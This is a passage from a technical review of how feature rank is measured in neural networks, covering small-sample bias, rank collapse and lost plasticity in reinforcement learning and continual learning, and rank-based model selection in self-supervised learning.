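where P is the number of inputs in the sample, Q is the number of units recorded, and "true" is the participation ratio for unlimited inputs and units. The formula has the same form as the one for electrical resistors in parallel, so the measured value is always below the smallest of the three numbers.

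The 1/P term comes from comparing each input with itself. One can compute the participation ratio without finding any eigenvalues, by taking the dot product of every pair of feature vectors. If all the vectors have length 1, the reciprocal of the participation ratio is the average squared dot product over all P² pairs, including those that pair an input with itself. For two different inputs, the squared dot product averages 1/true. For an input paired with itself it is always 1, and a fraction 1/P of the pairs are of this kind. Averaging over all the pairs gives

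1/measured = 1/P + (1 − 1/P) · (1/true)

which is close to 1/P + 1/true when P is large. The 1/Q term arises in the same way from pairing each unit with itself.

Chun and colleagues assume that the inputs and the units are independent random draws, that P, Q and the true value are all large, and that the features are centred. They also assume that the inputs' feature vectors all have about the same length, as do the columns of the matrix. If a few inputs produce much longer vectors than the rest, the sample behaves like a smaller one. For example, if only a tenth of the inputs activate the layer, all equally strongly, 256 inputs count as about 26.

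Neuroscientists usually record only some of the neurons in a brain region, but anyone with access to an artificial network can record every unit in a layer. The 1/Q term then disappears. If the true participation ratio is 100, the formula gives these results:

| Inputs | Measured participation ratio | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 67% |
| 256 | 72 | 28% |
| 5,000 | 98 | 2% |

Rearranging the formula shows that the fractional shortfall always equals the measured value divided by the number of inputs, so we can calculate it without knowing the true value. For example, a participation ratio of 72 measured from 256 inputs is about 72/256, or 28%, too low.

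Small samples also make differences between networks look smaller. With 50 inputs, a network with a true value of 100 would score 33 and one with a true value of 1,000 would score 48, so a tenfold difference would look like one of less than 50%. Using the same number of inputs for both networks prevents sample size from creating a false difference, but a real difference can still look too small. Mazzucato and colleagues matched the number and length of trials when they compared the activity of taste neurons in rats before and after a taste, and they still found fewer dimensions after the taste.

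### A correction for small samples

Since the bias comes from pairing each input with itself, Chun and colleagues leave those pairs out. Without centring, their method averages the squared dot products over pairs of different inputs, then divides the average product of the two squared lengths by that average. In the example with 50 inputs and a true value of 100, the squared dot products between different unit-length vectors average 1/100, so the estimate is about 100 instead of 33. The estimate can exceed the number of inputs, unlike any rank of the feature matrix itself.

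Centring makes the calculation longer, because subtracting a mean computed from the sample mixes every input into every row. The corrected version expands the formula into sums over up to four inputs and keeps only the terms in which all of them are different, so it needs at least four inputs. A separate version corrects for the choice of units, and a combined one corrects for the choice of both inputs and units. Computing time grows with matrix size at the same rate as for the ordinary participation ratio.

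The numerator and denominator of the corrected estimate are each unbiased, but their ratio is still biased, usually by a small amount. The correction also doesn't reduce random variation. In Chun and colleagues' approximation, the corrected estimate varies somewhat more from sample to sample than the uncorrected one.

The first test of the method used artificial data with 50 true dimensions and some added noise. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, while the uncorrected one was far too low. The method was then applied to the base version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The activations at the last token (the last word or piece of a word) of each sentence formed a matrix with one row per sentence and 4,096 columns.

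With only some of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio fell, while the estimate corrected for the choice of inputs stayed nearly constant. Correcting only for the choice of units made almost no difference, as expected when all units are present. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected values were much too low in every layer, but overall they still rose towards the middle layers and fell after them. The corrected values showed finer differences between layers. Nobody knows the true value for Llama 3, so this test shows only that the estimate is consistent across sample sizes.

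The correction applies only to the participation ratio. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) studies the effective rank of a covariance matrix estimated from K examples and finds a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/K. Its size also depends on the whole spectrum, so two layers with the same true effective rank can need different corrections. The bias produced a hump at small K in the paper's curve meant to show when more labelled examples stop helping a classifier.

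### Stable rank needs more data

Stable rank can be even more sensitive to sample size than the participation ratio. The clearest case is a layer whose features are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally and independently in every direction. With d units, the true value of every soft rank is then d. In a finite sample, however, some directions vary more than others by chance. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result of random-matrix theory, describes the resulting spread of the covariance eigenvalues. If the true eigenvalues are all 1, the largest measured one is about (1 + √(d/n))² for n inputs, and the average of their squares is about 1 + d/n. This gives

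stable rank ≈ d / (1 + √(d/n))²

participation ratio ≈ d / (1 + d/n)

With 512 units and 512 inputs, the largest eigenvalue is about 4, so the stable rank is about 512/4 = 128. The participation ratio is 512/2 = 256, which matches the formulas of Chun and colleagues and of Mazzucato and colleagues.

| Inputs | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 88 | 171 | 199 |
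| 512 | 128 | 256 | 311 |
| 5,120 | 296 | 465 | 487 |
| 51,200 | 423 | 507 | 509 |
| Unlimited | 512 | 512 | 512 |

The error in stable rank shrinks with the square root of d/n, while the error in the participation ratio shrinks with d/n itself. Coming within 1% of the true value takes about 50,000 inputs for the participation ratio but about 20 million for stable rank. Stable rank needs more because it divides by the largest eigenvalue, which chance inflates most. With 512 inputs, the measures based on unsquared singular values come closer to the true value, with effective rank at about 412 and the 99% rank at about 459.

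Isotropic features are an extreme case, and a small sample gives a much better estimate of stable rank when a few directions dominate. Ipsen and Saibaba cite a bound on the number of inputs needed to estimate the covariance matrix to a given accuracy, relative to its largest eigenvalue, when features are normally distributed with mean zero. The bound grows with the true stable rank and not with the number of units, so a low stable rank is easy to measure from a small batch.

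One dominant direction makes stable rank easier to estimate from a small sample, but it doesn't do the same for effective rank. If one direction has half the variance and 10,000 equal directions share the rest, the true effective rank, computed from squared singular values, is 200. A sample of 256 inputs can span at most 256 directions, so the measured value is only about 32. The true and measured stable ranks are both about 2.

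For feature rank, a small sample can push singular values across the threshold in either direction. Lyle and colleagues use 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000 states in different experiments within one paper. Suppose a layer has 512 isotropic directions, each with a true scaled strength of 0.02. With 1,000 inputs, the measured strengths would range from about 0.006 to 0.034, so some would fall below a threshold of 0.01 and not be counted. With 50,000 inputs, they would range from 0.018 to 0.022, and all would be counted.

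### Inputs that resemble one another

All these formulas assume independent inputs, but tokens from the same text are not independent, and neither are states from the same episode (one run of a game from start to finish). A sample of 5,000 states from five episodes may contain far less variety than 5,000 that each come from a different episode.

Sampling several states from the same episode can lower the measured participation ratio. Suppose the true ratio is 100, so the squared dot product of two unrelated unit-length feature vectors averages 0.01, but the average is 0.1 for two states from the same episode. With five equally long episodes, a fifth of all pairs come from the same episode. The overall average is then about 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028, and the measured participation ratio is about 35 instead of 98.

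The correction for small samples would barely help, because it removes only the pairs that match a state with itself. One could extend it to leave out all pairs from the same episode or text, but an estimate from only five episodes would still be noisy. One could also take one row per text, as in the Llama 3 test.

In reinforcement learning, the data also change during training, because the agent's behaviour determines which states it visits. An agent that learns to survive longer in a game sees more of the game, which could raise the measured rank even if the network's features for any given state stayed the same. Similarly, the measured rank could fall if the agent gets stuck in one room.

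Lyle and colleagues tested Rainbow, a game-playing agent, on 57 Atari games. They measured feature rank on states from each agent's replay buffer, its store of recent experience, so the data changed along with the network. In most games, the rank declined after the first checkpoint, at 10 million frames. They argue that changes in the data are unlikely to explain the fall, because an improving agent presumably sees more varied states, which would tend to raise the rank. This argument is weaker for agents that did not improve, which might have seen less variety over time.

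A more direct check is to store one set of states and run every checkpoint on it. *Representations Have Trajectories* does the equivalent for image classifiers, using a fixed subset of the training images without random alterations. In reinforcement learning, the drawback is that a later agent may rarely visit the stored states. Measuring the old and new networks on both the old and new states would separate the effect of changed features from that of changed data. Comparing the rank across networks on the same states would show the first effect, and comparing it across sets of states for the same network would show the second.

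Chun and colleagues also correct for a sample that over-represents some inputs. They weight each input by the ratio of how common it should be to how common it is in the sample. This works for categories of image, whose frequencies are easy to count. It is much harder for game states, and no weighting can make up for states that the agent never visited.

### What to report

For their ranks to be comparable, two papers both need to give the formula, since the names are unreliable, and specify whether it uses squared singular values. They should also report whether they centred the features and, if so, whether over inputs or units. Both should identify the layer, its width, and whether they measured the rank before or after the activation function, because a ReLU can turn features with a mean of zero into features dominated by their mean.

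Besides the number of inputs, a paper should state how many come from each text or episode, which policy produced them, and whether the set stays the same throughout training. For feature rank, it should also give the threshold and the average size of the activations.

A paper should show how the measured rank changes with the number of inputs, P. If the rank is still rising at the largest sample, it partly reflects the sample size. For the participation ratio, plotting 1/(measured value) against 1/P should give a roughly straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/(true value). *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* includes such a check with 50, 100 and 200 samples. The count levelled off at less than a quarter of its maximum possible value, which the paper presents as evidence that the sample size was not limiting the count.

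Resampling the same data cannot replace such a curve. The paper also repeatedly drew 200 samples from its original 200, allowing repeats, and the count varied by only one or two. But each draw contains only about 126 different samples, so the resampled counts tend to be too low. Their narrow spread shows that the measurement is repeatable but does not rule out bias.

When a large enough sample is impractical, a paper can still describe its number accurately. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) counts the directions that hold 95% of the variance in the gradients of several language models. For three of the larger models it used only 200 pieces of text, and the leading 128 directions were not stable between the two halves of such a sample. It therefore presents its counts of 96, 100 and 107 as properties of those samples, not of the models.

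## The case that falling rank means a lost ability to learn

Connecting rank with learning takes an argument, even when the rank is measured well. The usual argument starts with the network's last layer, and researchers have tested it mainly on game-playing agents and on networks that learn one task after another.

### What a readout loses

With the earlier layers fixed, a readout of features with n rows and algebraic rank r can match only the part of a target that lies in an r-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space of possible outputs. If the target is random, with equal variance in every direction, each direction holds on average 1/n of its squared length. The share that no readout can fit is then, on average,

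(n − r)/n

With 1,000 inputs, a fall in rank from 500 to 50 raises this share from 50% to 95%.

Real targets, however, are far from random. With 5,000 states and a layer of 512 units, a readout leaves about 90% of a random target unfitted even at full rank, yet agents with layers of this width learn to play well. The values they need to predict follow patterns, and a few directions may be enough to fit them if they are the right ones. The formula averages over all possible targets, so it does not measure how much a network loses on the targets it has to fit.

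The argument about learning speed applies to soft ranks as well. Gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size η, multiplies the remaining error along direction i by 1 − ησ_i² at every step. With η = 1/σ1², which fits the strongest direction in a single step, the share of the target learned along direction i after t steps is

1 − (1 − σ_i²/σ1²)^t

After 100 steps, a direction with a tenth of the top singular value is 63% learned, while one with a hundredth is only 1% learned and takes about 10,000 steps to reach 63%.

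These figures are for plain gradient descent. They differ under Adam, the usual optimiser in reinforcement learning, because it rescales the step for each weight. More importantly, the calculation holds the features fixed, but real training also changes the earlier layers that produce them. Only experiments can show whether the whole network loses its ability to learn.

### Kumar and colleagues' diagnosis

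The first detailed evidence came from agents that learn by bootstrapping. Kumar and colleagues tracked the 99% rank in networks that estimate the future reward for each action in each state. They called its decline "implicit under-parameterization" because a network with many weights comes to behave like a much smaller one.

The first experiments used offline learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. The agent was DQN, a standard design for Atari games. After an initial learning period, the rank of its features fell, often to between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 units, and its scores generally got worse as the rank fell. A dataset four times as large that covered the games much more broadly did not prevent this.

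The same thing happened when agents collected their own experience. DQN normally makes one gradient update for every four steps of play. Making more updates per step caused the rank to fall further and the scores to get worse, even though it should let an agent learn more from the same experience.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the readout argument in a gridworld, an environment small enough for them to calculate the best possible values exactly. They fitted those values with a linear readout of the agent's features. The error grew steadily as the rank collapsed, and by the end of training the features could not predict the values at all. Nobody can calculate the exact values for Atari games, so there they measured how well the network fitted its own bootstrapped targets. In the game Seaquest, that error also rose as the rank fell. The gridworld test is better evidence than the (n − r)/n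 formula because it shows the error growing on a target the agent needed to learn, but like the formula, it holds the features fixed.

To find the cause, they changed one part of the training at a time:

| Change to the training | Did the rank still collapse? |
|---|---|
| Reinitialise the network before each round of fitting | Yes |
| Evaluate one fixed policy instead of improving it | Yes |
| Use an algorithm that keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour | Yes |
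| Replace bootstrapped targets with the rewards actually collected | No |

The targets in the last row, called Monte Carlo returns, are sums of recorded rewards, so they do not depend on the network's estimates. Because only the targets changed, this comparison is good evidence that bootstrapping causes the collapse. In the gridworld, training on the exact values also gave a much higher rank than bootstrapping.

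The reinitialisation test, also in the gridworld, complicates the link between rank and plasticity. Each round began with a new network and kept only the targets from earlier rounds, so damage to the weights could not carry over, yet the rank still collapsed. A low rank can therefore come from the targets, even if the network started the round with its full ability to learn.

The evidence linking rank to performance is weaker than the evidence linking bootstrapping to rank. More updates per step lowered both the rank and the scores, but the extra updates could have lowered the scores in some other way, for example by making the agent overfit its early experience. Kumar and colleagues write only that low rank is "strongly associated" with poor performance, and Klein and colleagues cite a larger study in which this association depended on the learning rate and the activation function.

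### Why bootstrapping favours strong directions

Kumar and colleagues offer two mathematical explanations. The first replaces the neural network with kernel regression, a common simplified model of very wide networks. In this model, fitting a set of targets shrinks every pattern in them. A pattern to which the kernel gives strength g keeps a fraction g/(g + c) of its size, where c sets the amount of regularisation, so patterns with the smallest g shrink most.

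Let the matrix A stand for this shrinking, R for the rewards, γ for the discount factor and P for the transition from each state and action to the next. One round of bootstrapping turns the value estimates Q_k into

Q_{k+1} = A(R + γPQ_k)

If the estimates start at zero, repeating this k times gives

Q_k = A(I + S + S² + … + S^(k−1))R, where S = γPA

The sum in brackets, M_k, is the matrix in their theorem. If S multiplies a pattern by s, then M_k multiplies it by 1 + s + s² + … + s^(k−1). Here is what happens to a strong pattern with s = 0.9 and a weaker one with s = 0.5:

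| Rounds | Strong pattern | Weak pattern | Weak divided by strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |

Both patterns grow, but the weak one grows more slowly, so the singular values of M_k become less equal and its 99% rank tends to fall. The theorem assumes S is a normal matrix, which means its patterns are at right angles to one another. If S also has no negative eigenvalues, the 99% rank never rises from one round to the next. Otherwise it can rise occasionally, but the trend is downward.

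This result is weaker evidence about features than it may appear, because M_k converts rewards into values and is not a feature matrix. The growing inequality is also not necessarily a fault. If c = 0, fitting shrinks nothing, and as the rounds continue M_k approaches (I − γP)⁻¹, the matrix that converts rewards into exactly the right values. That matrix has the same kind of inequality between patterns, because a single reward raises the value of every state that leads to it, which makes values smoother than rewards. Some of the decline in the theorem would therefore occur even in a method that gets every value right.

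The second explanation does concern features. It uses a deep linear network, which has several layers but no activation functions. Under some assumptions about the starting weights, each singular value of the feature layer changes at a rate proportional to

σ^(2 − 2/(N−1))

where N is the number of layers, multiplied by a factor for how much a change in that direction would reduce the error. If this factor is equal for two directions in a four-layer network, one that is a tenth as strong changes about 22 times more slowly. Strong directions therefore pull ahead during each round of fitting.

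Bootstrapping is supposed to make the loss of rank cumulative. When the new targets are close to the network's previous estimates, the old weights already fit them well, so there is little pressure to add directions. Any preference for low rank can then remove a few more in every round. But Kumar and colleagues assume this preference. They model each round as minimizing the error plus a penalty on the rank, which they describe as a simplification. The derivation shows how a small preference for low rank could build up, but not how strong the preference is in a real network.

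### Sparse rewards

If rank measures the ability to learn, the two should fall together. Lyle and colleagues measured both in their 2022 paper. They first trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits with 30 sets of targets in succession, each from a different random function. Small networks became worse at fitting new targets, but networks with about a million parameters became better. So whether a long series of targets harms a network depends on how hard the targets are for a network of its size.

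They then took checkpoints from three kinds of Atari agent and trained them to fit random targets. In most games, later checkpoints fit the targets modestly worse than earlier ones.

They measured feature rank on 5,000 stored states for three kinds of agent, with three random seeds each. The games included Pong, where points come often, and Montezuma's Revenge, where they are very rare. The rank was higher when rewards were dense, and it fell consistently only when they were sparse. The fall was greatest for QR-DQN, an agent whose many separate outputs together predict a range of possible returns. These outputs resemble the many readouts in the paper's simplified model of an agent that never receives a reward.

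In games with dense rewards, the agents became worse at fitting new targets, but their feature rank did not consistently fall, and it often rose a good deal early in training. A researcher who tracked only the rank in these games could have missed the loss of plasticity.

Lyle and colleagues also compared rank with scores, using games in which the agent Rainbow plays worse than humans. In most games, agents either had a low feature rank and scored less than half as much as an average human, or had a high rank and tended to do better. But the games differ in many ways, including how often they give rewards. Rare rewards make a game harder to learn and also lower the feature rank, so they could produce this correlation even if rank had no effect on learning.

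Lyle and colleagues used a version of Pong that rewarded the agent for winning points but did not penalise it when its opponent scored. In one unlucky run, the agent's features collapsed, and it solved the game only after they had recovered. Lyle and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently high feature rank appears to be necessary for progress. They add that it is not sufficient, since an agent also has to explore well, work out which actions earned a reward, and update its estimates stably.

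If the features are the same in every state, it follows logically that the agent cannot act differently in different states until they change. The Pong run does not show how much rank an agent needs beyond that. It is a single run, and a few lucky points could explain both the recovery and the learning, because they would give the network something other than zero to predict and the agent something to imitate. A stronger test would keep the rank low while the agent continued to receive rewards. The run does show that ordinary training can sometimes reverse a collapse.

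### Long sequences of tasks

An agent that plays badly collects different data from one that plays well, which makes lost plasticity hard to isolate. Dohare and colleagues avoided this problem by using image tasks whose data do not depend on the network's performance. In Continual ImageNet, a network learns to tell apart thousands of pairs of classes, one pair at a time. For each pair, it trains on 1,200 images, seeing each 250 times, and is tested on another 200. The tasks do not get harder on average, so a lasting fall in accuracy means the network has become worse at learning.

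Networks with ordinary training classified up to 88% of test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did only slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. The experimenters reset the output layer for every new task, so output weights left over from the previous task cannot explain the decline.

The experiment that adds CIFAR-100 classes five at a time used an 18-layer network with most of the standard aids to training, including batch normalisation and a small penalty on large weights. The network's advantage over a freshly trained one disappeared after 40 classes. For a reinforcement learning test, Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk forwards using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that improves a policy in small updates. When the friction of the floor changed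 every 2 million steps, the ant walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse.

It also failed when the friction never changed. Its average reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Experiments of this kind usually stop at about 3 million steps, which may be why few researchers had noticed the problem.

| Experiment | Performance | Inactive units | Rank |
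|---|---|---|---|
| Continual ImageNet | 88% at best in early tasks, near or below a linear network by task 2,000 | not shown | not shown |
| CIFAR-100, five classes at a time | ahead of a fresh network at first, 5% behind at 100 classes | rapid rise in units active less than 1% of the time | 99% rank falls |
| Digits with scrambled pixels, 800 tasks | improves at first, then falls steadily | up to 25% dead | effective rank falls |
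| Ant, constant friction | improves for 3 million steps, then collapses | most units dormant | 99% rank falls sharply |

Dohare and colleagues suggest that the low-rank solution to each task is a poor starting point for the next. In the digit experiment, they measured the rank just before each new task and found that it kept falling. As the rank falls, the network can represent fewer solutions to a new task unless it first rebuilds its features.

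The evidence for this explanation is a correlation over time. As the rank fell, dead units became more common and the weights grew, and either change could slow learning. A dead unit passes no gradient back to its incoming weights, and large weights often make the error surface harder for gradient descent to follow. The digit experiment also has two exceptions to the correlation. Shrink and Perturb, a method that shrinks all the weights and adds a little noise, preserved almost all the network's plasticity, even though the effective rank was lower than with ordinary training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, increased the loss of plasticity but left the rank, dead units and weights about the same. Dohare and colleagues conclude from the dropout result that the loss of plasticity must have other causes.

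### Collapse in PPO policies

PPO usually trains a critic network, which predicts rewards, and an actor network, which chooses actions. Only the critic learns values, as the networks in Kumar and colleagues' study do. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) asked whether the actor's features collapse too. They measured rank as the smallest number of directions that hold 99% of the sum of squared singular values. Squaring gives weak directions less weight than they have in the 99% rank.

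They trained agents on six Atari games and on four simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using two activation functions for each body. The actor's rank fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight MuJoCo set-ups. The pre-activations, the values that enter a layer's activation functions, grew in all of them. PPO makes several passes over each batch of experience before discarding it, and more passes made the pre-activations grow faster and the rank fall sooner. Performance eventually collapsed in three of the six games and with three of the four bodies.

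In the same study, Moalla and colleagues measured plasticity directly by training saved copies of the actor to imitate a randomly initialised policy. The error remaining after training rose sharply around the time the rank collapsed. The random policy had generated the data for this test in advance, so changes in the agent's own experience cannot explain the rise in error. Those changes could explain part of the fall in rank, because Moalla and colleagues measured rank on the states the agent was visiting at the time.

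By the end, every unit in the actor's feature layer was dead. The actor's output depended only on the bias terms, so each action's probability was the same in every state. Researchers often monitor a policy's entropy to make sure it has not settled on a few actions too early. Monitoring entropy would not have revealed this failure, because the collapsed policy had high entropy.

PPO has a safeguard meant to prevent such drastic changes. Once the probability of an action in some state has changed by more than a set fraction, that state stops contributing to the update. But the safeguard depends on updates for one state having little effect on others, which isn't the case when all states share one feature.

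For example, suppose the only working feature has a value of 1 in state x and 3 in state y. The agent has two actions, each with a starting probability of 0.5 in both states, and training favours the first action in both states. With a limit of 20%, the first action's probability should stop at 0.6. It reaches 0.6 first in y, where the feature is larger, and y stops contributing. But the probability in x is still only about 0.53, so updates from x keep changing the weights that both states share. When the probability in x reaches 0.6, the probability in y is 0.77, a rise of 54%. If the feature had opposite signs in the two states, each state's updates would undo some of the other's progress.

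Moalla and colleagues found the same pattern in real training runs, but only at very low ranks. In the Atari game Phoenix, rank had no significant correlation with the size of the violations while rank was high, so a fall from 300 to 100 would not have predicted any trouble with the safeguard. The violations became severe when rank fell to single digits. They therefore limit their causal claim mainly to the period around the collapse, although they argue for acting earlier because the features deteriorate gradually.

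Their results for the critic show that performance can also decline before rank does. In most environments, the critic's rank fell substantially only after the actor had started to play worse and rewards had become rarer, so its low rank was probably a result of poor performance. But in Gravitar, a game with sparse rewards, the critic's rank collapsed first.

### Duplicate and frozen units

None of these experiments explains why gradient descent doesn't rebuild the lost features. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* proves that it can't rebuild them in two situations, one with frozen units and the other with duplicate units.

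A unit is frozen if its activation function is flat at every input it receives. The gradient for each incoming weight is a product of three numbers: the value arriving through that weight, the slope of the activation function, and the error signal from later layers. If the slope is always zero, so is the gradient, and the incoming weights never change. A ReLU unit freezes when its input is always negative. A tanh unit, whose output is between −1 and 1, freezes in practice when its output is always very close to either limit.

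Measures of dormancy can miss the second case. Klein and colleagues note that a tanh unit stuck near 1 is highly active, so it does not count as dormant. It also adds a constant column to the feature matrix, which can raise the rank by one unless the features are centred.

Duplicate units have a different problem, which is that gradient updates keep them identical. If two units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they have the same activation on every input and receive the same error signal, so their gradients are equal. A layer of 512 units made up of 256 such pairs therefore has a rank of at most 256, and no new task can raise that limit. The theorem also covers larger groups of units, and it requires only certain sums of the weights between groups to be equal, rather than the weights themselves. Momentum and Adam do not break the symmetry if the units are duplicates from the start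 of training.

The paper tests this by training a small network and then building a wider one from copies of its units. With ordinary gradient descent, the copies stayed identical and the wider network learned just as the small one did, so the extra units did not help it learn.

This proof establishes cause and effect for duplicate and frozen units, not for low rank in general. Two units with identical incoming weights but different outgoing weights have the same activations, so they lower the rank as much as true duplicates do. But they receive different error signals, so the next update generally makes their incoming weights different. Two layers can therefore have exactly the same feature matrix even though training can raise the rank of only one of them.

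The trap also requires the units to be exact duplicates. In ordinary fully connected networks, a single update with noise about 1% of the gradient's size was enough to start separating them. Vision transformers, a type of image model, also left the duplicated state after a small disturbance, but they stayed close to it. Units in real networks are rarely exact copies, so it is unclear how often training gets stuck this way.

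The paper looks for such units in networks trained on 40 tasks in a row, each with five classes from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. As training accuracy fell, dead or duplicate units became more common and the effective rank declined, though the mix of these changes depended on the type of network. These correlations do not establish that the units caused the fall in accuracy.

The theory also implies that the number of dead units and the rank can rise together. A ReLU unit with a strongly negative bias is active on only a few inputs. Two such units are seldom active at the same time, so their outputs are less correlated than their pre-activations, and the participation ratio rises. Training that favours varied features can therefore push units towards being dead, meaning inactive on every input.

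### Vision transformers in 2026

Most of this evidence comes from small networks. Sun and colleagues extended it to ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with 12 blocks. They trained the model on 200 tasks in succession, each with five CIFAR-100 classes. Its average accuracy was 0.590, which was 14.9% below that of a model they reinitialised before every task.

The effective rank of the features stayed fairly stable in the early blocks but fell quickly in the deeper ones. Feed-forward modules had a lower effective rank than attention modules at every depth, their weights grew faster, and they accumulated inactive units. Sun and colleagues therefore identify these modules as the main bottleneck, but this evidence is also correlational, since the rank fell in the same places where the weights grew.

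They also froze the first 11 blocks and trained only the last, which gave higher accuracy than training all the blocks. They suggest that conflicting tasks gradually disrupt the early layers when all the blocks keep training. If so, the harm began in blocks whose effective rank had hardly changed.

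## The case that high rank marks good self-supervised features

Researchers who train image models without labels use rank both to detect damage and to choose between models. The training loss is little help to them. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, for example, the worst network had the lowest loss. Rank seems a natural substitute because the easiest way for a network to do well on its training task is to stop distinguishing between its inputs, which lowers the rank of its features.

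### Why agreement alone leads to collapse

Researchers make altered copies of an image, called views, by cropping it or changing its colours, for example. An encoder turns each view into features. If the loss is the squared distance between the features of two views, constant features reduce it to zero, and halving all the features cuts it to a quarter. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, prove that constant features are still optimal if the network must also predict the features of hidden parts of an image, because constant features are perfectly predictable.

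Self-supervised methods avoid collapse in different ways. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR push different images apart. VICReg penalises any output whose standard deviation falls below 1 and any correlation between outputs. DINO trains a network to match a slowly changing copy of itself. None of these guarantees that the features use every direction. In SimCLR, for example, the push weakens as features become more alike, because every other image is then equally similar and no direction stands out.

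*A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) credits Hua and colleagues with the first illustration of dimensional collapse. Jing and colleagues then worked out two ways contrastive training can cause it.

### Two causes of dimensional collapse

The first cause is strong alteration of the images. Take an encoder with a single linear layer W, so that an input x has features Wx. Jing and colleagues show that training changes W at the rate

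dW/dt = WX, where X = Σ0 − Σ1

Here Σ0 measures how much different images vary, and Σ1 how much two views of the same image differ. If X stays fixed, the weights along an eigenvector of X with eigenvalue λ change in proportion to e^(λt). Suppose brightness has a variance of 1 across images, but the alterations change it with a variance of 3. Then λ is −2, and by t = 2 the network's response to brightness has shrunk to 2% of its original size. This suits the training task, because brightness no longer helps to match two views of one image.

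The second cause needs no strong alteration, only more than one layer. In a network with two linear layers, the layers gradually align, so that each direction passes through one singular value in each layer. If both singular values equal s, they grow at the rate

ds/dt = λs³

With one layer, the rate would be λs, so directions with the same λ would grow by the same percentage whatever their strength. With two layers, a direction that starts a tenth as strong grows by a percentage 100 times smaller, so the strong directions pull ahead, as in Kumar and colleagues' deep linear networks. Jing and colleagues saw this in a simulation with 16 × 16 weight matrices, where the lowest few singular values stayed far below the rest.

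In practice, self-supervised methods add a projector, a small network that sits on top of the encoder during training. The loss applies to the projector's outputs, and researchers discard it after training. Jing and colleagues found that the encoder's features collapsed when they trained SimCLR without a projector. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained with labels on the frozen features, reached 51.5% accuracy on ImageNet without a projector, 61.1% with a linear one and 66.5% with a two-layer nonlinear one.

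A fixed low-rank linear projector reached 62.3%, slightly better than a trainable one. So the outputs that the loss acts on can have low rank while the encoder's features remain useful. Jing and colleagues' theory covers linear projectors and does not fully explain why nonlinear ones protect the encoder.

### RankMe

Garrido and colleagues were the first to use effective rank to choose models without labels. Their measure, RankMe, is Roy and Vetterli's effective rank of the projector's outputs, computed with unsquared singular values and a tiny constant added to each value's share of their sum. They used 25,600 training images for outputs with 2,048 dimensions. In their tests, 10,000 images gave more than 95% of the final value, so finite-sample bias is a minor concern here.

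The selection rule is to train one model for each value of a hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training) and keep the one with the highest RankMe. If several tie, the rule is to keep the model trained with the value at which RankMe first reaches its maximum. Garrido and colleagues compared this with choosing by accuracy on labelled ImageNet validation images. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe on the chosen model's encoder features.

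| Method | Hyperparameter | Chosen with labels | Chosen by RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | covariance weight | 68.2 | 67.8 |
| VICReg | invariance weight | 68.2 | 67.9 |
| VICReg | learning rate | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| VICReg | weight decay | 68.0 | 67.8 |
| SimCLR | temperature | 68.5 | 67.1 |
| SimCLR | learning rate | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| SimCLR | weight decay | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| DINO | teacher temperature | 72.3 | 72.2 |
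| DINO | student temperature | 72.4 | 72.4 |

The average loss is just under 0.4 points and the worst is 1.4. Selecting the VICReg learning rate with α-ReQ, a rival label-free method that measures how quickly the spectrum decays, gave only 59.5%. RankMe's losses were sometimes larger on other datasets. Using RankMe to select the covariance weight reduced accuracy at recognising car models from 55.7% to 51.1%.

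These are good results for a number that takes a couple of minutes to compute. But each test varied one hyperparameter while the others stayed at values that earlier researchers had mostly found using labels. Garrido and colleagues also warn against using RankMe to compare different methods, because other things besides rank affect accuracy.

### What rank limits in a linear probe

In their theoretical argument, the labels form a matrix Y with one row per image and one column per class, with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. A linear probe with a bias term, applied to features of algebraic rank R, produces outputs of rank at most R + 1. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the probe's squared error is at least the sum of the squared singular values of Y beyond the first R + 1.

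With C equally common classes, Y has C equal singular values, so the share of Y that no probe can fit is at least

(C − R − 1) / C

For 1,000 classes, this is 90% at a rank of 99 and zero at a rank of 999. For ten classes, a rank of 9 is enough. This limit is much weaker than the one for random targets because class labels have a low rank, and it gives no reason to prefer a rank above the number of classes.

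It also concerns squared error rather than accuracy, and low-rank features can still give high accuracy. Suppose an encoder places 1,000 classes at evenly spaced points on a circle, and the probe's weights for each class point towards that class. The right class then always has the highest score, so accuracy is 100% with a rank of 2. Such features would be fragile, though, because neighbouring classes are only 0.36 degrees apart.

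The theorem applies to algebraic rank, not to soft measures. An invertible transformation can change a soft measure without affecting what a probe can fit. RankMe also measures the projector's outputs, while the probe uses the encoder's features. Garrido and colleagues fill these gaps with observations that accuracy on the two layers rose and fell together, that test accuracy followed training accuracy, and that the rank on ImageNet had a correlation above 0.99 with the rank on other datasets.

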